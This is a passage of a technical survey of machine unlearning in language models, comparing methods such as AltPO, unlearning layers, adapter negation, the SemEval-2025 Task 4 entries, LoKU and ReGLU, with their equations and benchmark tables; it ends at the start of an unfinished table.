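AltPO's alternative answers harm nobody on TOFU, because the people in it, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa, are fictional. With a real person, the same procedure trains the model to give false biographical details to anyone who asks, and the errors may spread to related facts. In one example from Sun and colleagues, training replaced Germany with the United States for a man born in the German village of Rantzau, and the model afterwards placed Rantzau itself in the state of New York.

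Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, measured this spread on RWKU, a benchmark of 200 real public figures. Their "retain cost" is the accuracy lost on retained questions divided by the accuracy lost on forget-set questions. They also used HaluEval, a test of how often a model hallucinates, on subjects unrelated to the forgotten people. For Llama-3-8B, they found:

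| Method | Accuracy, forget set | Accuracy, retain set | Retain cost | Share without hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | 0.708 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.657 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.662 |
| Refusals | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.851 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.454 |
| Plain training on false passages | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.382 |

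AltPO forgot the most but did more than twice as much damage per unit of forgetting as ascent. On Mistral-7B, it cut the share of answers without hallucination from 0.819 to 0.566, while ascent and NPO lowered it only slightly. Refusals scored high, but Ye and colleagues suspect that HaluEval rewards a model for refusing too often. They still consider invented answers the worse side effect, because a little more training can partly correct excessive refusals, whereas truthfulness is hard to restore.

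Mekala and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that a similar earlier method, tested on RWKU, made models invent facts about people outside the forget set, and they added the retain loss to prevent this. How much the new figures count against AltPO therefore depends on how much retained data its runs included. Mekala and colleagues also suggest filtering out answers the model is unsure of, which is one reason for sampling several alternatives, but they did not test such a filter. Their broader reply is that a retrained model would make things up too, and that developers can train the model to refuse once the sensitive facts are gone. This fairly describes TOFU's standard, but a developer who follows it must add another training stage before the model is fit to answer questions about real people.

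Vague answers avoid most of the problem because they are true, if useless, such as saying that someone can be reached through a communication channel. Ye and colleagues tried instead to make falsehoods less damaging. They noticed that independently written substitutes contradict each other, for instance by saying that Stephen King was born in Beijing and in Tokyo. The gradients opposed each other in nearly half of all pairs of false passages, compared with fewer than a tenth of pairs of true ones. So they gave each person one consistent false biography and discarded any passage that departed from it. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 0.488 to 0.376 while accuracy on the retain set stayed at about 0.57, which lowers the retain cost from roughly 0.80 to 0.65. A mixture with 90% consistent passages brought no such improvement in forgetting.

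This remedy conflicts with AltPO's use of several alternative answers. Mekala and colleagues want the alternatives to disagree so that the model never becomes confident in any one falsehood, and they got much better forget quality with five alternatives than with one. Ye and colleagues tested consistency only with plain training on passages, so contradictions may do less harm under AltPO's loss. But a developer who removes the contradictions teaches the model a single coherent false life story about a real person, which the extra alternatives were meant to prevent.

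## Training only added layers: the first adapter methods and the SemEval-2025 competition

The methods so far differ mainly in the answer that the model learns. In 2023, two groups of researchers focused instead on which weights to train. They froze the original model and did all the unlearning in a small set of added weights. Their work predates TOFU, MUSE and WMDP and mostly uses models that were small even then, so the results are dated. The designs remain more relevant, and the SemEval-2025 competition tested several later adapter methods on the same hidden test.

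### Unlearning layers

In *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, Chen and Yang (2023) inserted small layers into T5, a family of language models from Google. They placed these layers after the feed-forward networks in the model's blocks and trained only the added layers, about 0.5% of the parameters. Unlike LoRA, which changes an existing matrix, these layers add a step to the computation.

The original model serves as a teacher. The student is the same model with the new layers in place, and it should agree with the teacher on the retain set and disagree on the forget set. With F for the teacher and F′ for the student, the loss is

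$$L = \alpha\sum_{x_r}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x_r)\,\|\,F'(x_r)\big)-\sum_{x_f}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x_f)\,\|\,F'(x_f)\big)+\lambda L_{\text{task}}+\gamma L_{\text{LM}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the correct answers in the retain set. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is T5's pretraining loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so that the model gets worse at filling in masked words there. Training alternates between one epoch on the retain set and one on the forget set.

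This method is close to GradDiff, even though it uses a teacher. When the teacher assigns almost all probability to one answer, the KL divergence reduces to the negative log of the student's probability for that answer, which is the ordinary loss. Subtracting it amounts to gradient ascent. The resulting objective has no lower bound and provides no substitute answer for the student to learn.

In one test, T5-base had learned from 20,000 film reviews to tell positive ones from negative ones, and had to forget the 0.5% that mentioned certain people or films:

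| Method | Accuracy, new reviews | Accuracy, forget set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 93.2 | 100 | – |
| Retrained | 92.8 | 92.5 | 6,685 |
| Retraining only the affected part (SISA) | 92.4 | 91.5 | 1,580 |
| GradDiff on all weights | 92.0 | 68.6 | 4,400 |
| Unlearning layers | 93.0 | 65.7 | 1,200 |

Chen and Yang treat a lower score on the forget set as better, and their method did best by that standard. But the retrained model judged 92.5% of the reviews in that set correctly, because a competent model can tell whether a review is positive without having trained on it. With the unlearning layers, T5 misjudged about a third of them, so its accuracy was much further from the retrained model's than SISA's was. SISA needs more storage because it trains on separate slices of the data and saves checkpoints, and it lost some accuracy on the retained reviews.

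When Chen and Yang removed the KL terms from their loss, accuracy on the forget set rose to 90.8, almost the retrained model's score. They took this as evidence that the KL terms cause most of the forgetting. The result also suggests that these terms cause most of the overshoot, which pushes accuracy on the forget set below the retrained model's. However, removing them also lowered accuracy on new reviews to 91.4.

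Forgetting below the retrained model's level makes more sense when the data are wrong. In another run, 10% of the reviews had false labels. The unlearning layers cut agreement with those labels from 91.2% to 5.0%, and accuracy on new reviews rose from 91.8% to 93.0%, slightly above the retrained model's 92.5%.

The time saved depended on the task. For film reviews, training the added layers took 18% as long as retraining. For summarizing chat conversations, it took 61% as long with T5-base and about 72% with the larger T5-3B. As with LoRA, every example still has to pass through the frozen model, and removing the added layers restores the original model.

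### Merging deletion requests

Requests for deletion arrive one after another. Chen and Yang trained a separate unlearning layer for each request and then merged the layers without further training. Let $X_i$ be the internal representations of request i's examples as they enter the layer, and $W_i$ the weights learned for that request. The merged weights should give each set of examples nearly the same output as its own layer did. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

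$$W_m=\Big(\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i\,W_i$$

The formula is a weighted average in which each layer has the most weight along the directions its own examples use. If the examples for two requests use entirely different directions, the merged layer reproduces both changes exactly. Where the directions overlap, the merged layer is a compromise between the two changes. A developer needs to keep only the matrix $X_i^{\top}X_i$ for each request and can delete the examples.

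After three requests, each covering 1% of the training data, the merged layer had 92.4% accuracy on new reviews and 60.8% on the forgotten ones. A single layer trained on the three requests in turn had 91.0% and 64.2%. Merging therefore reduced accuracy on new reviews less, but both versions were again far below the retrained model's 90.0% on the forgotten reviews.

### Subtracting an adapter

A different way to use added weights is to teach the model the unwanted behaviour first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, a different group from the one behind NPO, trained a LoRA adapter on toxic comments and then subtracted it. Training turns the frozen matrix $W_0$ into $W_0+BA$, and negation turns that into

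$$W_0-BA = W_0+(-B)A$$

Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of only one of the adapter's two factors, B. Flipping both would change nothing, because (−B)(−A) equals BA, and the model would stay as toxic as the adapter had made it.

This avoids the runaway updates of gradient ascent. The adapter learns by ordinary descent on a loss with a minimum, and the step in the opposite direction has a fixed length, which a developer can shorten by a factor λ. Huang and colleagues later used the same idea in a method that memorizes the forget set and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. The idea assumes that reversing the weight changes made while learning something makes the network forget it, which is only approximately true for small changes.

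Zhang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 large by sampling 1,000 sentences from each model and scoring them with a toxicity classifier. Perplexity on ordinary text measured the damage:

| GPT-2 large | Average toxicity | Toxic sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| LoRA trained on toxic text | 0.43 | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Same LoRA, negated | 0.01 | 0.1% | 16.67 |
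| Full fine-tuning on toxic text | 0.59 | 50.2% | 16.46 |
| Same change, negated at half strength | 0.04 | 2.0% | 16.94 |

After the adapter was negated, only one sentence in 1,000 was still toxic. Zhang and colleagues suspect that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning because it changes fewer weights and so disturbs fewer unrelated abilities. This is unusually direct early evidence for the adapter hypothesis, since both versions used the same data and each had its own λ. But they caution that the full fine-tuning results are only a reference point. The LoRA model was also less toxic than the fully fine-tuned one before negation.

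Subtracting 40% of the toxic change from Alpaca-LoRA, a chat model with its own adapter, reduced the share of toxic replies to toxic instructions from 20% to 6%. GPT-4's helpfulness rating on normal instructions fell from 7.87 to 7.63. Combining two adapters is less exact than negating one, because the method adds the A matrices and the B matrices separately. Multiplying the sums produces cross terms such as $B_1A_2$, which belong to neither adapter.

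An adapter trained on bad text also learns useful things, such as how to write a sentence. A follow-up from the same summer, *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), therefore extracts the unwanted part of an adapter and subtracts only that part. All this work targets a tendency rather than a particular set of documents. GPT-2 became less likely to write insults, but the experiments do not test whether any specific text became harder to recover.

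### SemEval-2025 Task 4

SemEval is a series of public competitions in language processing, and its 2025 edition included the unlearning contest for which Chen and colleagues built their random-token method. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorize 1,387 short documents, and the models then had to forget roughly half of them. The documents were invented stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers and home addresses, and real Wikipedia biographies from OLMo's original training data.

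Teams developed their methods on public examples and submitted code, which the organizers ran on private ones. The organizers withheld the private data because a team could have used it to train a new model on the retained documents and submitted that. Each run had eight A100 processors, with 40 gigabytes of memory each, and a one-hour limit. Each team could enter up to five versions, and only the best counted. Ramakrishna and colleagues received more than 100 submissions from 26 teams.

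The final score is the average of three numbers. The task score combines twelve tests, since each of the three kinds of document has a completion test and a question test, on both the forget and the retain set. Like TOFU's model utility, it is a harmonic mean. The next number comes from a membership inference attack like the one in MUSE, here on the real biographies. If AUC is the attack's success rate, with 0.5 for guessing, then

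$$\text{membership score}=1-2\,\lvert \text{AUC}-0.5\rvert$$

The last number is accuracy on MMLU. The 7B model scored 0.494 before unlearning, and the organizers rejected any entry below 0.371.

The table shows the top five entries on the 7B model, with a rejected entry and the organizers' gradient-ascent baseline for comparison:

| Entry | Approach | Final | Task | Membership | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
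| AILS-NTUA | GradDiff with LoRA | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
| ZJUKLAB | NPO, two merged LoRA adapters | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
| YNU | Random tokens | 0.470 | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | Steering activations | 0.376 | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | Reciprocal of the loss | 0.326 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 |
| SHA256 (rejected) | GradDiff on five layers | 0.711 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 |
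| Baseline | Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 |

Without the MMLU threshold, SHA256 would have won and plain gradient ascent would have beaten the teams in fourth and fifth place. SHA256 trained only the first five layers of the model, and *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a 46% loss on MMLU. Restricting training to a small part of the model is evidently not enough to protect its general abilities.

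AILS-NTUA's lead over ZJUKLAB came entirely from the membership score. ZJUKLAB was ahead on the other two measures, and on those alone AILS-NTUA would have tied with YNU.

### The winning entry

Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, kept the GradDiff loss and changed the order of the training data. They divided the forget set into chunks of 32 examples and trained on one chunk at a time for five epochs, restarting the optimizer and learning-rate schedule for each chunk. Every forget example came with seven retain examples, drawn in order from the retain set, which they repeated when it ran out. Each step put one forget example on one processor and seven retain examples on the others. By this arithmetic, training on the public data used each forget example five times and each retain example about 34 times.

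Premptis and colleagues first tried separating the two kinds of training by running ascent on a chunk and then descent on retain examples. The ascent damaged the retained answers, and the descent repaired them but also brought back the forgotten ones. In the three runs they report, the model ended up answering 84% to 100% of the forget-set questions exactly, depending on the kind of document. The descent used no forget examples, so the ascent cannot have removed the answers from the weights. Because of this result, the final version mixes retain examples into every step.

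The result depended heavily on the number of training epochs per chunk. With four, the attack's AUC was 0.94, so the model still predicted the forgotten text unusually well. With seven, the AUC was 0.29, so the model had become abnormally bad at predicting that text. Five epochs fell in between. The setting still worked on the private data, where the final score was 0.706, compared with 0.751 in the team's own tests. The method also came first on the 1B model, with 0.688.

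To see what an ideal score would look like, the team trained the base OLMo model on the retained documents alone. Its task score was 0.844. It could not reach 1 because some answers are easy to guess. All the invented email addresses, for example, follow the pattern of a name at the same domain. AILS-NTUA's official task score of 0.827 is therefore close to ideal, while ZJUKLAB's 0.944 probably reflects too much forgetting. (The reference figure comes from the public data, and the base model had already seen the Wikipedia biographies in its original training.)

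The winning model still had obvious faults. It produced strings of "10 10 10" for many forget-set prompts, some retained documents and most general questions. Its continuations of retained stories had an overlap of only 0.493 with the originals.

### What the hidden test revealed

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained two LoRA adapters with NPO and retain losses. One adapter forgot too much and the other too little, so the team merged them by dropping the smallest changes, choosing the dominant sign for each weight, and averaging the values that agreed with it. In their own tests, the two models had membership-inference AUCs of 0.022 and 0.818, while the merged model had an AUC of 0.501, almost exactly the ideal of 0.5, and a final score of 0.806. On the private data, the same method had a membership score of 0.048 and a final score of 0.487.

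Xu and colleagues tried five ways of merging, which scored from 0.244 to 0.806, and also adjusted how many small changes to drop, so the balance they found probably suited those particular examples. If they had published only their own method's results on the data they tuned it for, they would have reported 0.806. A competition exposes this kind of overfitting because nobody can tune on the private data. Each team also tunes its own method, whereas in ordinary papers the researchers tune the rival methods too, often less thoroughly. The organizers' baselines, which used one fixed learning rate, show how poorly an untuned method can do.

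Ramakrishna and colleagues interpret ZJUKLAB's low membership score as a sign of incomplete removal. However, the formula gives the same low score for excessive removal, and the model's behaviour suggests that this is what happened. It answered "6 6 6" when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and its accuracy on 50 such general questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35. The damage barely affected its score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. YNU's score of 0.139 is ambiguous for the same reason, so it need not mean that traces of the forget set remained.

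### How much LoRA contributed

LoRA entries placed first and second on the 7B model, and first, third and fifth on the 1B model. But the teams also used different losses, data and settings, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of the adapters. No leading entry combined LoRA with substitute answers. AILS-NTUA used LoRA with gradient ascent, while YNU used substitute answers but is not among the LoRA entries in the organizers' list.

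The clearest benefit of training only adapters is lower memory use. At two bytes per number, full fine-tuning of the 7B model with Adam takes at least 56 gigabytes, which is more than a single processor in the competition can hold. The organizers supplied software that splits the training state across processors, but AILS-NTUA could keep a complete copy of the model on each processor because it trained only adapters. LoRA is also convenient for NPO, which constantly compares the current model with the original. Bronec and Helcl (2025), who came third on the 1B model, combined the two methods and got the original model's probabilities by switching the adapter off, so they did not need a second copy of the model.

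The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is AILS-NTUA's test of LoRA against training only the last few layers, averaged over three runs:

| Trained weights | Final | Membership | MMLU | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16, five epochs | 0.751 | 0.951 | 0.430 | 17.5 |
| Last 8 layers, six epochs | 0.712 | 0.842 | 0.442 | 16.1 |
| Last 4 layers, seven epochs | 0.670 | 0.694 | 0.499 | 11.9 |

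LoRA forgot more effectively and varied less between runs, but training the last four layers fully preserved the model's MMLU score and took less time. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning. Researchers still study training selected existing layers as an alternative to adding new ones. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) selects layers that strongly influence the forget set but have little influence on the retain set, partly so that later compression will not erase the change.

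The time limit also affected the winning entry. In a slower experiment, Premptis and colleagues used one processor and updated the adapter after every example, with three retain examples for each forget example. This model wrote coherent text in nearly all the cases where the submitted model had failed, and its MMLU score rose to 0.519, above the starting point. It scores about 0.695 by the competition's formula, lower than the 0.751 of the version that filled its answers with tens.

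## LoKU: why gradient ascent fails inside LoRA and how to repair it

AILS-NTUA won the competition with GradDiff inside a LoRA adapter, but the team did not report results for the same method applied to all the weights, so its win doesn't show that the adapter protected the model. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, compared full fine-tuning with adapters under the same loss and found that training about one per cent of the parameters through adapters did more damage than training all of them.

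### GradDiff with and without an adapter

The experiment used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Each forget set contained 32 passages of 200 tokens, drawn from 20,000 that are easy to extract from a trained model, and Wikipedia text served as the retain set. Training continued until the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. Cha and colleagues measured this by how many ten-token sequences the model's continuations shared with the originals and by how often its top prediction was the correct next token. A run that missed the target on either measure after 20 epochs counted as a failure. Because of this stopping rule, successful runs reached a similar level of forgetting and differed mainly in what else the model lost.

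Perplexity on the Pile rose much more with adapters of rank 16 than with full fine-tuning:

| GPT-Neo model | Perplexity before | Full fine-tuning: epochs / perplexity | LoRA: epochs / perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 17.8 | 4.6 / 54.2 | 8.6 / 129.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 12.8 / 10.8 | 19.3 / 31.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | 8.0 / 17.9 | 14.0 / 61.1 |

On the largest model, average accuracy on nine reasoning tests fell from 52.3% to 51.8% with full fine-tuning and to 45.9% with LoRA, although the adapter contained only 0.7% of the parameters.

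Both arms used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them equally. But Cha and colleagues report that raising the rate or training longer until the adapter forgot enough also made the model lose its reasoning and dialogue abilities. A different rate alone would therefore probably not have solved the adapter's problem.

### Plain ascent at four ranks

For plain ascent inside LoRA, the evidence comes from TOFU. Cha and colleagues trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for five epochs, all at one learning rate for each model. For Llama-2-7B and the 5% forget set, the table gives word overlap with the correct answers on the forgotten and retained authors, followed by model utility:

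| Rank | Ascent: forgotten / retained / utility | GradDiff: forgotten / retained / utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.93 / 0.98 / 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.64 / 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 0.97 / 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.48 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.82 / 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.44 / 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.49 / 0.54 |

A lower rank protected utility, but mostly because the model forgot less. Under ascent, the overlap on the forgotten and the retained authors fell almost together as the rank rose. Lower ranks limited how much the model changed but did little to direct the change at the authors it was supposed to forget, so their effect resembles stopping early. On the 10% forget set, utility after ascent was 0.39 at rank 4 and zero at the three higher ranks.

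The run at rank 32 in the table even passed TOFU's forgetting test, with a p-value of 0.114, although its utility had nearly halved.

### What goes wrong

Cha and colleagues trace the damage to the ascent loss. They point out, as the NPO paper does, that this loss has no bound. Its gradient also spreads over the whole vocabulary, because lowering one word's logit raises the logits of all the others. They add that some passages need more updates than others, but ascent treats them all alike.

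The spreading is a bigger problem when the model is unsure. Ascent raises each alternative in proportion to its probability, so when the model is confident, a few likely words get most of the push. But suppose the original word has a probability of 0.30, the runner-up has 0.20, and thousands of other words share the remaining 0.50. Ascent then gives those thousands of words 71% of the upward push, and most of them would make no sense in the sentence.

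Neither fault is specific to LoRA, since full fine-tuning uses the same loss. LoRA made matters worse by slowing the forgetting, which Cha and colleagues attribute to a lack of plasticity. On the largest GPT-Neo model, LoRA needed 14 epochs and full fine-tuning needed eight. In the extra epochs, the unbounded loss could keep changing predictions for passages the model had already forgotten. This explanation fits the results, though a direct test would be to drop each passage from training as soon as the model had forgotten it.

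### The inverted hinge loss

The proposed replacement is the inverted hinge loss. If $p_t$ is the probability of the original word and $p_v$ that of the most likely other word, the loss at each position is

$$L = 1 + p_t - p_v$$

It lies between 0 and 2 and reaches zero when the runner-up has all the probability. To find how a descent step changes the logits, one needs the derivative of a probability $p_i$ with respect to a logit $z_j$. This is $p_i(1-p_j)$ if i and j are the same word and $-p_ip_j$ if they differ. Applying it to both probabilities and reversing the sign gives these changes:

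$$\begin{aligned}\text{original word:}&\quad -p_t(1-p_t+p_v)\\ \text{runner-up:}&\quad +p_v(1-p_v+p_t)\\ \text{any other word } u\text{:}&\quad +p_u(p_t-p_v)\end{aligned}$$

With "Ron" at 0.90, "Hermione" at 0.08 and "her" at 0.02, the direction is about (−0.162, +0.146, +0.016), so "Hermione" gets about nine tenths of the upward push. In the example where thousands of words share half the probability, those words' part of the upward push falls from 71% to 19%.

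The push on "Ron" is at first stronger than the 0.10 under ascent, but it later fades. After five steps of size 1, the probability of "Ron" has fallen to 0.39, compared with 0.72 under ascent. After ten steps, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.94 and 0.02, and the next push on "Ron" is only about 0.09, compared with nearly 1 under ascent. Once "Hermione" is more likely than "Ron", the loss also starts to lower all the other words, as the sign of the third line shows.

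The formula contains a hidden form of relabelling. Write p for the list of current probabilities, and $e_t$ and $e_v$ for lists with a 1 in the place of the original word or the runner-up and 0 elsewhere. The whole direction is then

$$p_v\,(e_v-p)\;-\;p_t\,(e_t-p)$$

The first part is an ordinary descent step towards the runner-up, multiplied by the runner-up's probability. The second is an ascent step on the original word, multiplied by that word's probability, so the ascent weakens as the word becomes unlikely. The inverted hinge loss therefore combines relabelling with a limited form of ascent. AltPO also trains the model towards a substitute and away from the original, but its substitutes are complete answers written before training. The inverted hinge loss instead uses the model's second choice at each position as the label, which can change during training.

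### When the second choice is also forbidden

In this example the runner-up to "Ron" is "Hermione", so the model still draws on the novels. Whether the runner-up is acceptable depends on how much the developer wants to remove. If the target is one person's phone number, the runner-up for a digit is probably wrong and harmless. If the target is an invented author's profession, the runner-up may be a plausible falsehood, like those AltPO is designed to generate.

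The method is riskier when the model must forget a whole book or field, because the context that makes the original word likely also makes other words from the same source likely. In a passage that mentions both Ron and Hermione, training could lower the probability of "Ron" and raise that of "Hermione" in one sentence, then do the reverse in the next. The runner-up may also be another correct answer to the same question, or a synonym, which changes the wording of a copyrighted passage but not its content.

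Cha and colleagues did not test whether the replacement tokens also came from the material to be forgotten. Their extraction measures compare the output with the original tokens, so replacing "Ron" with "Hermione" counts as forgetting.

The loss also applies to ordinary words, so in "my name is Harry" it replaces "name" and "is" with the model's second choices. This kind of damage led Eldan and Russinovich to reject gradient ascent. The bound limits the damage but does not prevent it.

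### Giving the adapter a better start

The inverted hinge loss made training more stable, but unlearning was slow in an ordinary adapter. On the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, training ran for all 20 epochs, and the model still predicted 44.6% of the forget-set tokens correctly, compared with about 31% for GradDiff in the same kind of adapter. Cha and colleagues suspected that random initialization was partly responsible. Because an ordinary adapter begins with zeros in B, A receives no gradient at the first step.

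LoKU's alternative, Fisher-initialized low-rank adaptation (FILA), fills the adapter with existing weights that seem to matter for the forget set. For each weight in the original model, FILA first averages the squared gradient of the ordinary loss over the forget set. This average is the empirical Fisher information, and a high value means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions of those texts. FILA then repeats the calculation on the retain set and divides the forget value by the retain value to get the weight's relative importance. A weight with a forget value of 4 and a retain value of 0.5 scores 8, while a weight with 4 on both sets scores only 1, because general language ability depends on it too.

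The next step is to find a low-rank product BA that matches the original matrix W most closely where the importance is high. With a separate importance for every entry, this has no direct solution. FILA therefore gives each row one value, the square root of the sum of its entries' relative importance. If D is the diagonal matrix of these values, a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength, provides the answer. Keeping the r strongest directions of

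$$DW \approx USV^{\top}$$

gives the adapter its starting values:

$$B^{*}=D^{-1}US^{1/2},\qquad A^{*}=S^{1/2}V^{\top}$$

Finally, FILA subtracts the adapter from the frozen weights, so that $W^{*}=W-B^{*}A^{*}$. The sum of $W^{*}$ and $B^{*}A^{*}$ is still $W$, so the model behaves as before until training begins. But the adapter now contains part of $W$, and both of its matrices can change from the first step.

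Deleting this adapter leaves $W^{*}$, which lacks the part of the original weights that FILA moved into the adapter. Restoring the original model therefore requires a copy of the adapter's starting values or of the original weights, whereas with an ordinary adapter deletion is enough.

### What the loss and the start each contribute

The combination of the inverted hinge loss and FILA is called Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning, or LoKU. Cha and colleagues tested each part separately, always with a retain loss. On the largest GPT-Neo model, with rank-16 adapters, they obtained these results:

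| Trained weights and method | Epochs | Reasoning | Dialogue | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| All, GradDiff | 8.0 | 51.8 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| All, inverted hinge | 6.6 | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| LoRA, GradDiff | 14.0 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |
| LoRA, GradDiff with FILA | 6.8 | 44.8 | 9.3 | 68.7 |
| LoRA, inverted hinge | 17.8 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| LoRA, inverted hinge with FILA (LoKU) | 10.3 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

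Most of the improvement came from the loss, which cut the adapter's perplexity from 61.1 to 22.2. FILA then reduced it to 16.0 and saved more than seven epochs. With GradDiff, FILA also made forgetting faster but raised perplexity, because it sped up a loss that was already damaging the model. The effect was worse on TOFU, where GradDiff with FILA ended with zero utility for both models, across all three forget sets and all four ranks.

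The table also shows that full fine-tuning with the inverted hinge loss beat LoKU, which uses the same loss, on reasoning, dialogue and perplexity at all three model sizes. On the smaller models the margins were small except in perplexity (18.1 against LoKU's 24.0 on the smallest). Cha and colleagues describe LoKU as competitive with full fine-tuning, which is fair for some of these scores.

The adapter's advantage must be that it saves compute and memory, and the compute saving also depends on the size of the model. LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which take roughly a third of the work in a training step, so an epoch takes about two thirds as much compute as in full fine-tuning. On the largest model, LoKU's 10.3 epochs would then take about as much compute as 6.9 epochs of full fine-tuning, which needed 6.6. On the smallest, LoKU's six epochs would take about as much as four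 epochs of full fine-tuning, which needed 17.2. Cha and colleagues plot compute against performance for the smallest model only. The memory saving is the more reliable benefit because it does not depend on the number of epochs.

Adapter placement also affected forgetting. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, but on the smallest GPT-Neo, adapters on the query and value matrices alone did not reach the forgetting target within 20 epochs, even at rank 32. With adapters added to the feed-forward layers, the model reached the target much more often. A placement that works for learning a new task may therefore be wrong for erasing a memorized passage.

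### LoKU on TOFU

On TOFU, LoKU preserved utility very well. For Phi-1.5 it stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 in the listed results, compared with 0.52 before unlearning, and for Llama-2-7B between 0.61 and 0.65, compared with 0.63. Forget quality was much less consistent. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the 10% forget set:

| Rank | Forget quality | Truth ratio, forget set | Word overlap, forget set | Utility |
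|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| LoKU, 4 | 0.293 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| LoKU, 8 | 0.0000004 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| LoKU, 16 | 0.0000000009 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| LoKU, 32 | 0.00004 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

Only the smallest adapter passed. The larger ones overshot the retrained model on truth ratio and word overlap. Cha and colleagues note that at ranks 8 and 16, forget quality peaked during training and then fell. They compare this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it requires a retrained model.

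LoKU passed in two of the 24 cases, which covered two models, three forget sets and four ranks. The other pass was Phi-1.5 at rank 16 on the 10% set. On the 1% set, LoKU's best scores were 0.004 for Llama-2-7B and 0.031 for Phi-1.5. So the evidence that LoKU limits damage is much stronger than the evidence that it reproduces a model that never saw the forgotten authors.

The comparison with other methods needs some caution because they all used LoKU's learning rate. NPO with a retain loss had a utility of only 0.44 to 0.47 on Llama-2-7B and failed the forgetting test at every rank. Mekala and colleagues had tuned it separately and reported a utility of 0.64 and a clear pass on the same forget set.

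A model's output can differ greatly from the information it retains, as a refusal baseline in these runs shows. At rank 32, word overlap on the forgotten authors fell to 0.23, but the length-adjusted probability of their original answers was still 0.94, compared with 0.99 before unlearning.

### Directions instead of weights

*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, April 2026) keeps the adapter but reconsiders where it should act, and criticizes FILA's use of importance scores. Its objection rests on superposition, the tendency of a network to use the same weights for several unrelated concepts. A weight that helps the model recall an invented author's profession may also help it with other professions, and scoring weights one by one cannot separate the two uses. FILA's formula can also give a high score to a weight that hardly matters to either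 set, because dividing one tiny number by an even tinier one gives a large result.

Their method, ReGLU, looks at the outputs of each layer instead. It passes a small sample of forget and retain examples through the model and records the outputs in two matrices, $C_F$ and $C_R$, which describe how strongly the outputs vary in each direction. It then computes

$$C_{\Delta}=(1-\beta)\,C_F-\beta\,C_R$$

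and takes the r directions with the highest values. If Q contains those directions as columns, the adapter starts with $B=Q$ and $A=Q^{\top}W_0$, so that it acts on the part of the layer's output that lies along them.

The weight β sets how much overlap with the retain set is acceptable. Suppose that one direction has a strength of 4 on the forget set and 3 on the retain set, while another has strengths of 2 and 0. With β at 0.5, they score 0.5 and 1, so ReGLU ranks the direction that the retain set does not use higher. With β at 0.3, the setting that worked best, they score 1.9 and 1.4, so the shared direction ranks higher. Because even the best setting can favour a direction that both sets use, the method also needs protection during training.

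That protection is a penalty on B for pointing along the main directions of the retain set's outputs:

$$L_{\text{ROL}}=\lVert B^{\top}P\rVert_F^{2}$$

Here P contains those main directions, and the expression adds up the squared overlaps between them and the columns of B. (Null-space projection is a stricter way of keeping an update away from retained material.)

Xiao and colleagues tuned each method separately and kept only versions with at least 95% of the original utility, which makes their comparison fairer than one with a shared learning rate. The TOFU columns below give the base-10 logarithm of forget quality for Llama-2-7B, where a pass is anything above −1.3. The WMDP columns give the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, another open model, on biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, where lower means more forgetting:

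| Loss and adapter | TOFU 1% / 5% / 10% | WMDP biosecurity / cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | – | 64.7 / 44.5 |
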